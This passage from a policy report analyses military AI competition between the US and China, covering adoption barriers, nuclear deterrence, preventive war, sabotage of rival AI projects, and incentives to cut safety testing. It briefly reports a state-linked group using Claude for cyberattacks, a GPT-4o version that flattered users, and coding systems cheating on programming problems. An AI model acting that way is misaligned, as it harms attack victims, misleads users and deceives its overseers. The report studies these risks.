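Chinese military writers report many of the same problems. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Officers and researchers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wrote 20 of them, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Many of these writers believed AI could help China overtake the United States, but worried that the PLA was still behind. Like their American counterparts, they doubted that their networks would survive a major war and that AI systems were trustworthy enough. They also described problems that may matter more in China, including poor collection and management of military data, a lack of high-end sensors, and weak standards and testing.

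Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career in China, so the complaints that do appear are more credible, although an engineer who reports a shortage may also be asking for funding. Most of the articles also came out before ChatGPT. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) surveyed about 370 articles on military theory that the PLA's official newspaper published in 2023, 132 of which discussed the military use of AI. The writers of those 132 knew that intercepted messages and reconnaissance data arrive unlabelled, that enemies mix in false information, and that a language model answers unreliably about military matters missing from its training data. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, concludes that the PLA is betting on AI despite understanding these limits.

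China's purchasing records show that the PLA wants AI for many uses. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) is based on thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, including requests for command, intelligence, targeting and cyber operations. These requests show what the PLA wants, but not whether it works. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, also from Georgetown University's CSET, counts 2,857 notices of contracts the PLA awarded and 1,560 organisations that won at least one. But only 338 of those organisations won two or more, and state-owned companies and research institutes with long ties to the PLA still lead. China's commercial technology companies are therefore a less direct source of military strength than their size suggests.

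Manufacturing is China's clearest advantage. Frank O'Donnell of the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network told Desmarais, in *'AI is the key to global power status'*, that China can easily produce hundreds of drones like those it displays in public. It is much harder to tell how autonomous these drones are. Bresnick, interviewed for the same article, asks whether the "AI-enabled" drones in China's 2025 military parade can choose targets or only navigate. He also points out that the PLA has not fought a war since 1979, so it has to rely on simulations, while American forces have recent combat data. O'Donnell adds that China is short of advanced chips. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick use the PLA's requests to argue for keeping China short of them.

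Outsiders cannot quantify China's adoption time from this. Its factories should shorten production, but its lack of combat experience should lengthen testing and training. In a long war, the factories would matter more than the inexperience, because both sides would gain combat experience while the United States was still trying to replace Chinese parts.

### Three theories of who benefits

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine. It calls AI an enabler, a technology that improves many others, rather than a weapon such as a missile. Who gains from AI depends on what Horowitz calls adoption capacity. The financial part is the cost of the hardware and whether the technology has a commercial market. The organisational part is how much an armed force must change what it does and who holds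 status in it. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and used carriers mainly for spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and turned carriers into floating airfields.

Horowitz derives two scenarios from this. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, companies in many countries will develop or copy it, and first-mover advantages won't last long. If the most useful systems are purely military, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, they will be harder to copy and early adopters will gain more. In either case, the strongest military risks falling behind because it has the most to unlearn.

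Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, accept the comparison with electricity but draw a different conclusion. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes warfare through many small improvements, and that it improves weapons and raises industrial output, but only over decades. Factories began using electric generators in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory accordingly. The Army's use of the Shadow as an accessory to the helicopter resembles that first stage.

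In this theory, the country with the broadest industrial base in a new technology benefits most from it. Before the First World War, the Russian military paid for electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. It pioneered electronic jamming in 1904. But Russian industry imported its transformers and measuring instruments, and the war cut off the supply. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans read Russian marching orders sent by radio and took about 100,000 prisoners. Britain, which had a strong electrical industry, broke German codes and tracked German ships.

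Russia was generally poorer than Britain, so Ding and Dafoe also test their explanation on submarines, which have far fewer uses than electricity. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, with 18 modern boats before the war, some as good as any abroad. This comparison gives their explanation some support, but Russia's submarines also suffered when Germany stopped supplying their engines, and one historical case cannot establish a general rule. If AI follows the same timetable as electricity, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s, though Ding and Dafoe allow that new technologies may now spread faster.

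Horowitz disagrees most directly with Ding and Dafoe about commercial technology. In Horowitz's first scenario, the spread of this technology narrows the gap between armed forces. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying a generator did not electrify an army, and that laggards can stay behind for decades. But their theory does not clearly favour the United States over China. America has the better chips and models, while China makes the drones, batteries and motors that AI would control. America's dependence on Chinese parts looks uncomfortably like Russia's on German ones.

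A third theory concerns individual weapons. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that advanced weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Britain's revolutionary battleship *Dreadnought* entered service in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed 12 years later. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (Gilli and Gilli, The Diplomat, 2019) explains that a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, and that China lagged in engines and aerospace software as well as stealth. Designs stolen by hackers do not supply the experience needed to make thousands of parts work together.

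Horowitz considers stealth harder to copy than almost any other military technology of the past few centuries, so he would not expect AI to be as hard to copy. The evidence from drones supports him for cheap weapons. The United States copied an Iranian drone in under a year, and Russia and Ukraine copy each other's within months. Gilli and Gilli are more likely to be right about an unmanned fighter or a battle-management network, where the AI is one part of a large system. China did eventually build stealth fighters, so their complexity gave the United States only a temporary lead of about a decade.

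### Whether AI could remove the barriers itself

AI might remove the barriers above by designing weapons, writing the software that connects them and running the factories that build them. One of the Chinese articles in Takagi's survey describes a similar change in early 20th-century London, which had 300,000 horses and no good way to deal with their manure until cars replaced the horses.

Some of the Chinese articles suggest that language models could already speed up weapons research by writing control code for robots, which would also make production more accurate and reduce labour costs. This prediction does not show that any weapon has reached service sooner. Even a large gain in design speed might not help much. If AI had cut the Fire Scout's year of work before its first flight to a day, the aircraft would still have needed six more years of development and testing.

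The case for AI is strongest in software. Gilli and Gilli, writing in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, give the example of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code, or 5,900 per million, and a modern fighter has several million lines. They wrote before AI could do much of the work of finding and fixing defects. Coding agents that can do it would weaken one of their main reasons for expecting imitation to stay slow, and would help China as well as the United States. But engineers would still have to run an engine for thousands of hours to learn how its blades wear.

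Robots could eventually remove America's wage disadvantage. But robots also need motors, batteries and magnets, so the United States would have to solve its supply problem first or buy the parts from China. China also has a head start. It installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

Steckler asks a similar question about war, which has often forced armies to change quickly. The middle column of the table gives his view of how a total war with a country such as China would affect each barrier. The last column covers how advanced AI would affect the same barriers.

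| Barrier | Effect of a total war | Effect of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | More money and talent, but the hardest may remain | Better and smaller models, still short of combat data |
| Cultural inertia | Slow at first, then gives way | Little until the tools have proved themselves |
| Bureaucratic processes | Much faster | Faster paperwork, same approvals |
| Political obstacles | Among the first to fall | Little |
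| Industrial challenges | Parts and labour costs remain | Large once automated factories exist |
| Testing and evaluation | Faster, with a minimum standard | Better simulation, but field trials remain |
| Integration | Still difficult | Easier software links, but people still need training |
| Oversight | Some approvals become faster | None unless commanders give up decisions |

War and AI would remove different barriers, so a badly frightened government with advanced AI could move much faster than either column suggests. But the United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War, and it still put the B-29 bomber into production so hastily that it lost more of them to engine trouble than to the enemy.

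Faster adoption would also make a lead in the laboratory matter more. In the earlier example, American laboratories were seven months ahead, but China took four years to field a new ability and the United States took five, so China fielded it five months earlier. If AI halved both times, the United States would be one month ahead. If AI cut both to a tenth, the United States would keep almost six months of its seven-month lead. The winner-takes-all argument therefore depends on AI speeding up engineering, factories and armies as well as research. Horowitz doubts that any country would get far enough ahead in general AI to lock in its position before others caught up.

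### Cyber operations

Cyber operations already come close to that case. An attacker needs computers, a network connection and a flaw in the target's software, but no factory, launch catapult or supply of batteries. The attacker can rehearse on a copy of the target, and a program that works once can run against a thousand similar systems the same day.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude's output included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Still, the group adopted the technology almost at once. It could also use an American model directly, as an army could not use a rival's fighter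 jets, so the lag between Chinese and American laboratories did not hold it back.

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 also favour a quick attacker. An intelligence agency able to exploit one would need computing power and intercepted messages, but no new weapons. Defence is slower because organisations must find old encryption across thousands of machines, replace it and test the replacement. Bureaucracy, testing and integration hold back the defender more than the attacker in cyberspace.

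A cyber attack still has to achieve something that matters in a war. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on a network that the Ukrainian military used. Ukraine kept fighting, and Starlink terminals began to arrive within days. Better AI could find more such weaknesses and exploit them all at once, which might blind an army for the first hours of a battle over Taiwan. The attacker would need ships, aircraft and missiles ready to take advantage of those hours, and a nuclear-armed opponent might still be able to retaliate.

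## Whether an AI lead could defeat nuclear deterrence, and the incentive to attack first

A state with second-strike capability can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities, so it can fall behind in every other kind of weapon and remain too dangerous to invade. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, gives North Korea as an example in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND volume by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power without a powerful ally of its own. Today its nuclear weapons deter an invasion, and the much larger American arsenal has not made it give them up.

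Fearon compares great-power war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the stronger one. Faster growth or better drones would help the AI leader in a conventional war, but its opponent could still raise the risk of a nuclear one. The lead would be decisive only if it removed the opponent's ability to retaliate.

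### What the leader would have to do

The country leading in AI could try to destroy its opponent's weapons before launch, cut commanders off from them, or shoot down the missiles in flight. To destroy the weapons before launch, it would have to hit submarines at sea, launchers on trucks, bombers and hidden stores of warheads almost simultaneously, because the opponent could retaliate with any that survived the first minutes. Cutting off the commanders would probably only delay retaliation, because engineers can repair communications. Some crews also already have orders for the worst case, such as the sealed letter from the prime minister that British missile submarines carry, to be opened if the government no longer exists.

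None of these methods has to be perfect if the leader combines them. An opponent with 600 warheads, about as many as China has, would have 30 left after a surprise attack that destroyed 95 percent of them. If missile defences then had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, an average of 0.3 would arrive, and the chance of at least one arriving would be 26 percent. With only the surprise attack, all 30 would arrive, and with only the defences, an average of six would. Against 1,600 warheads, roughly Russia's deployed force, the same combination would leave a 55 percent chance that at least one got through.

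No country comes near these rates today. The main American defence against long-range missiles is 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, enough to defend against a small North Korean attack.

### The case that advanced AI could do it

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had a technological lead he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

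Aschenbrenner thinks an AI lead would probably work against nuclear weapons too. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip across the border and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. In his view, a lead of a couple of years would bring "complete dominance", and a few months might be enough if AI improved explosively.

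Iraq had no nuclear weapons. His evidence on missile defence is also weak because it comes from a conventional attack. Israel and its allies stopped about 99 percent of the roughly 300 drones and missiles that Iran launched in April 2024. More than half were slow drones, and a country can tolerate a 1 percent failure rate against conventional warheads. If China launched all 600 of its nuclear warheads, six would get through at the same rate.

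*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most disputes while their nuclear deterrent stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overcome the deterrent. The paper suggests that AI might make this possible by making the ocean "transparent" to reveal submarines, locating every mobile launcher or running an effective missile defence, but it does not explain how any of these would work.

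Submarines are the most important case because they are the hardest nuclear forces to find. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), considers what would happen if AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have advanced by a century at the old pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, each meant to serve for decades. Before the last one was first deployed, sensing would be 50 years more advanced than planners would have expected it to be when that submarine retired.

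This is a thought experiment, and Pruet and colleagues stress how uncertain the technology is. A submarine's sound fades with distance until the noise of the sea drowns it out, so ten times as much research would not mean ten times the detection range. But the example shows a real weakness in Western and Chinese planning, because a navy that takes decades to replace its submarines would struggle if the science of finding them changed within a few years.

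### Fearon's objections

Fearon mainly doubts that an attacker could ever know its plan would work. Engineers can improve an air traffic control system because it runs every day and they see what goes wrong, but nobody can rehearse destroying another country's nuclear forces simultaneously, which involves thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people. Simulations help only if their assumptions are right, and the attacker would have no real data to check those assumptions against.

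An attack's chance of success can depend heavily on untested assumptions. Suppose an attack has 1,000 steps, all of which must succeed. If each step is 99.9 percent reliable, the attack works 37 percent of the time. If the true reliability is 99.5 percent, it works less than 1 percent of the time. A real plan would have backups, but a single wrong assumption, such as one about how a submarine sounds in cold water, could make the backups fail too.

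The defender can also make an attack harder without advanced AI. It can build decoy launchers and choose patrol routes by tossing a coin, which no AI can predict. Fearon draws here on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining the data from all the sensors needed for such an attack may be beyond any computer. A government can protect its nuclear systems from hackers by disconnecting them from outside networks and giving crews printed tables of codes.

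If a country's missile defences became nearly perfect, its rivals could stop relying on ballistic missiles. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because of American missile defences. Fearon points out that governments fail to keep drugs out of their countries and might also fail to keep out small nuclear bombs. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where no foreign navy could reach them.

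Rendall and colleagues reply that Fearon dismisses superintelligence because nobody can define what it would do, and that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Before modern medicine, nobody could have conceived of viruses, yet biological warfare became a real risk. They compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but no reason to think that disarmament is likely. Fearon anticipates this reply when he complains that people can win any argument if they are allowed to credit AI with any ability at all. He concedes that some abilities would defeat his case, such as brainwashing or blackmailing the officers who control the weapons.

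Timing is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument. His countermeasures work only if the defender has them before the attacker is ready. Timing matters in a similar way in Ukraine, where a new drone is useful only for a limited time. Decoy trucks might take months to build, and a new kind of submarine well over a decade. But the attacker would need more than a laboratory breakthrough to sink submarines. It would have to spread sensors across whole oceans and build weapons to act on what they found, and the defender could use some of that time to respond.

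Some of the countermeasures are also dangerous. Bombs hidden in foreign cities could go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands, and a missile that accepts no signals after launch cannot be recalled. Fearon accepts that states might restore their deterrents, but with a costly and dangerous arms race as the result.

He thinks a smaller lead in AI could still help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from one that has them. China might use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That would give China "subnuclear dominance" in the region that matters most to both countries, and the United States would then have to decide how much nuclear risk to accept to defend Taiwan.

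### A Chinese case for nuclear stability

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, of China Foreign Affairs University and Peking University, reach a conclusion similar to Fearon's by looking at the weapons themselves in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance", 2020). They treat AI as a data-processing tool that can improve the analysis of a radar signal but cannot create one, so even the best software cannot reveal a hypersonic missile that sensors cannot pick up.

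They also doubt that drone swarms could threaten nuclear forces. A drone with a conventional warhead cannot break open a hardened silo, and would have trouble reaching launchers in mountain tunnels deep inside a large country. There would be too few underwater drones to find every missile submarine in an ocean. Drones would have to be close to the launch site to shoot down a missile just after launch, and later in its flight the missile is too fast for them. AI could help existing interceptors recognise their targets, but would not make the interceptors cheaper or much more reliable.

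Jia and Wang go further and argue that AI makes peace between the great powers more likely. Both China and the United States depend on a small number of airfields, aircraft carriers, radars and command centres, and AI would make these easier to destroy. Each side could therefore cripple the other's conventional forces, which should discourage both from starting a war. This is the weakest part of their argument, because if whoever fires first can destroy the other's airfields before the planes take off, both sides have a reason to attack first in a crisis. Stable deterrence requires weapons that survive an attack, and Jia and Wang expect drone swarms to provide this only in a limited form and in the long run.

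Jia and Wang identify two remaining nuclear risks. American underwater drones sent to hunt China's attack submarines might also appear to threaten its missile submarines, and Beijing could respond as if its deterrent were in danger. A state whose conventional forces were declining might also try to compensate with nuclear threats. Jia and Wang address a narrower question than Aschenbrenner raises, because they wrote about the AI of 2020. They did not expect it to develop directly into general AI, though they allowed for sudden leaps.

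### Why belief matters even if deterrence holds

Even if Fearon is right that no AI could disarm a nuclear power, a government that believed otherwise might attack before its rival gained that ability. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter of the same volume, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, rather than on what it can do. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Such fears are easy to find in print. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, holds that the logic of mutual destruction "dissolves" because the first state to get general AI would keep its monopoly almost forever.

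Two governments may fight over a future shift in power even though a deal would spare both of them the losses of a war. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), Fearon explained this by what political scientists call the commitment problem. The rising state could promise to treat its rival generously later, but nothing would hold it to the promise once it was stronger. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

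In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize worth 1 a year. Each year the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole prize for good. The rising state's chance of winning is p₁ this year and p₂ from next year on. A unit of the prize received next year is worth δ today, and war costs the declining state c. It attacks now if

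δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The inequality compares war with the best possible peace, in which the rising state gives up the whole prize this year and offers only enough to avoid war next year.

Let δ be 0.9, so that keeping the prize forever is worth 10. War lowers the declining state's payoff by 1, and each side has an even chance of winning today. Fighting now is therefore worth 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 to that state. In both columns of the table, the rising state's chance of winning goes from 50 to 80 percent, over ten years in the slow shift and one year in the fast shift.

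| | Slow shift | Fast shift |
|---|---|---|
| Rising state's chance of winning next year | 53% | 80% |
| Value of fighting next year | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Best possible peace | 1 + 0.9 × 3.7 = 4.33 | 1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.9 |
| Value of fighting now | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| δp₂ − p₁ (war if above 0.01) | −0.023 | 0.22 |
| Outcome | Peace | War |

In the slow case, the rising state can avoid war by giving the declining state about two-thirds of the prize in the first year, and similar deals work in each later year. In the fast case, even the whole prize is too little. The declining state does better by fighting now once it expects the rising state's chance of winning a war to exceed about 57 percent next year.

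Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) gives a more general condition. Bargaining must fail if the amount the rising state could secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than a war would waste. The condition holds whichever side makes the offers, so it counts the costs to both. If war also costs the rising state 1, the threshold in the example rises from 0.01 to 0.19, but the fast shift, at 0.22, still exceeds it and leads to war.

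Nuclear weapons change this result by making war more damaging. If war does damage of 4 or more to the declining state, fighting now is worth at most 5 − 4 = 1, and the rising state can match that by handing over the prize for one year. (The formula above no longer applies when the damage is this high, because the declining state would rather accept nothing next year than fight.) Losing several cities would be far worse than a loss of 4, so the declining state would have to expect something much worse than losing the prize, such as conquest or the fall of its government, before it preferred nuclear war.

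Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same connection when they list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing. They consider such a war most plausible if a state cannot credibly promise not to use general AI to dominate its adversaries. Mueller, citing a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, notes that a state with a monopoly on general AI could also attack to stop others from catching up.

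Past cases are somewhat reassuring about the incentive to attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, although it had a huge nuclear arsenal and China had none, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq, unlike the United States and China today, could not respond with nuclear weapons.

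Another reason to expect restraint, according to Rendall and colleagues, is that leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction. That disbelief would disappear as the evidence accumulated. They think that if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, the other side might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China.

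### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A declining state would have more reason to attack first if it could stop the shift in power with little loss to itself. A cyberattack on a data centre might make this possible, since the state would not need to win a war if it could keep its rival from getting ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues build a strategy on this possibility and call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

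Under MAIM, a state sabotages any rival project that it sees as a bid for AI dominance. It might first secretly degrade a training run and then, if necessary, bomb the data centre. Since every state expects this response, none should make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the United States and China are already in roughly this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let outsiders see some of what happens inside them.

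Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing, which they reject, in a pay-off table that also helps show how the threat of sabotage is meant to work. If both states hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does. But if a state racing alone might be sabotaged, and gets 0 when the sabotage succeeds, the result can change. Once the probability of successful sabotage exceeds one in four, racing alone is worth less than 3, and each state does better by holding back as long as the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so the one-in-four threshold is illustrative.

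The threat works only if states can see a dangerous project in time. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing. Unreleased models are also hidden, and the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 stayed secret for months. States have not agreed when ordinary commercial research becomes a bid for dominance. A state that waits for proof may act too late, but if it acts early, it is attacking a rival's technology industry. If AI made research ten times faster, a month of debate in Beijing or Washington would give a rival time for research that used to take ten months.

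In his chapter of the RAND volume, Brundage wants any threat of force to refer to well-defined safety and security standards that a state has broken. This would make the threat easier to understand, but Beijing and Washington would first have to agree on the standards.

Sabotage also has to set the leader back far enough. Hendrycks and colleagues speak of its "relative ease", but Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and an attack delays it by three. It is still four months ahead, has copies of its models elsewhere, and will guard them better next time. Destroying the chips would cause a longer delay, but the American AI industry is spread over many companies and sites, so the attack would have to be very large.

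In April 2025, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney published an essay titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was more favourable to the proposal that month, and set out changes it would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

The threat of sabotage in return is not a strong deterrent either. Mueller, who wrote a response to MAIM with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, points out that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own best AI project to destroy the leader's. The follower would lose less than the leader if each side wrecked the other's best project. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse than damage to the follower's AI, which brings back the danger of a wider war.

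The danger that one side will attack first is the hardest part of the race to control. Threats of retaliation do little to deter covert attacks, because the victim may not know who was responsible, but such attacks also tend to achieve less. Missile strikes on data centres would do real damage, but nobody could launch them against the United States anonymously. Rendall and colleagues, citing Burdette and Demelash as well as Wildeford and Delaney, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

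The advice to build data centres far from cities shows how the aims of MAIM conflict. An attack on a remote data centre would kill fewer people and might be easier to contain, but that also makes attacking more tempting. Mueller notes that a state can make an attack look riskier by placing likely targets near civilians. Similarly, a government can reassure its rival by leaving its AI open to sabotage, or discourage attacks by protecting it, but it cannot fully do both.

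These problems are less severe for nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation for an event that nobody could miss. The retaliation would be terrible even if most of the missiles failed. MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on an intelligence estimate, and a partial success only delays the rival. The threat might discourage a government from concentrating its chips and scientists in one enormous crash programme, but it is much less effective against a lead that grows gradually inside several private companies.

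### Whether a faster race would be safer

Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the greatest danger comes before general AI arrives, while governments are unsure what their rivals can do. In her chapter, she compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that a fast race could be safer than a slow one if governments could follow each other's progress, and suggests that they track computing power and electricity use and publish test results. Once general AI existed, rival governments could use it to simulate crises and see how the other side might interpret their actions.

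Her argument is about misjudgement, which is a different cause of war from the commitment problem. In the numerical example, both states know everything, and in the fast case the declining state attacks because it can see what will happen next year. More openness would not prevent that attack, and a faster race would make the yearly shift larger. Openness would help in the slow case, where a deal exists but one side might misjudge the other's strength and ask for too much.

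Kreps argued for speed together with openness, but the race has become faster without becoming more transparent, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment show. She expected full general AI to take 15 to 30 years, while the AI Futures Project now expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Without more openness, the faster pace gives rivals less time to correct their mistakes.

Rendall and colleagues think the race itself creates uncertainty. Governments can count missiles but not AI capability, so two states may both expect to win a war. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already got into its command systems. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put safety and cooperation ahead of getting to general AI first, partly because they see little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence. They warn that China may decide it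 has to join a race if American officials keep describing one.

Mueller is less worried about war, because leaders usually avoid gambles that they recognise as large, and deterrence between great powers has held through many other disputes. China might not even want to stop an American breakthrough, since it could let the United States pay for the research, then steal the results and put them to use faster. He worries more about small, secret attacks that look safe but then escalate.

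His most practical advice is that the leading country should stop exaggerating how much general AI would increase its military power. This is hard for Washington to arrange, because AI companies attract investment by promising that their technology will change everything, and Chinese officials can read those promises too.

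## Why competitors cut testing and human judgement

A state that fears losing an AI race can cause a disaster without attacking anyone. It may skip tests to field a system sooner, or let software make decisions because people are too slow. Companies are tempted to do the same when a competitor is close behind.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this temptation as a game in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so every precaution a team takes lowers its score. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

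A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is small, the teams are close in ability, and cutting precautions can easily decide the race.

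In a race between two teams with µ and e both equal to 1, where neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each has an even chance of winning if both choose complete safety. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth 0.01. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it runs a 1 percent risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Each team therefore gains by cutting its own safety, and this remains true until both reach a safety level of 0.5, where winning is worth only half as much. Neither team can then do better by changing its own level, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. At this level, half of all races end in disaster, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, down from 0.5 under complete safety. With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

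Now suppose both teams know both capabilities, 0.8 and 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.3, and the follower could win with a level just below 0.2. The follower would take that risk, because it prefers a one-in-five chance of success to letting a hated rival win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, so that the follower could match its score only by taking no precautions. The leader then wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity, e. With an enmity of 0.5, the same leader could choose a level of 0.6.

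The table gives the risk of disaster for several cases, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The danger always falls when enmity between teams is lower or skill matters more. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

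Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams are safest when nobody knows who is ahead, because a front-runner that knows the size of its lead can work out how much safety it has to give up. Kreps, however, wants rivals to follow each other's progress so that they do not misjudge each other and go to war. Both could be right, in which case openness about progress would make war less likely and accidents more likely.

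The danger also depends on the gap between the leader and the runner-up, whichever country they are in. American laboratories are much closer in capability to each other than to Chinese ones, so the strongest pressure should come from domestic competitors. A seven-month lead over China gives an American company little time for testing if another American company is only weeks behind.

The game leaves out a lot. Armstrong and colleagues note that teams might have only vague information about capabilities, feel more enmity towards some rivals than others, or be unsure how safe they are. In the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, a reader suggested adding a government regulator and argued that a team may need some safety for its product to work at all. The game also assumes that there are no small accidents to learn from and that the first AI ends the contest, which is a pure winner-takes-all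 assumption. The percentages therefore mean little, but the directions of the effects are a useful guide to what to look for.

### Shorter tests at AI companies

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that companies already behave this way. In 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held a finished model for many months.

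Brundage accepts that testing became quicker partly because companies got better at it, but says that if this were the only reason, they would have fixed more of the known or easily discovered faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, cheated on programming problems. These faults did limited harm, and longer testing might have missed them too. The policies are stronger evidence because the companies named competition as a reason to lower their standards.

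### The Pentagon's orders on speed

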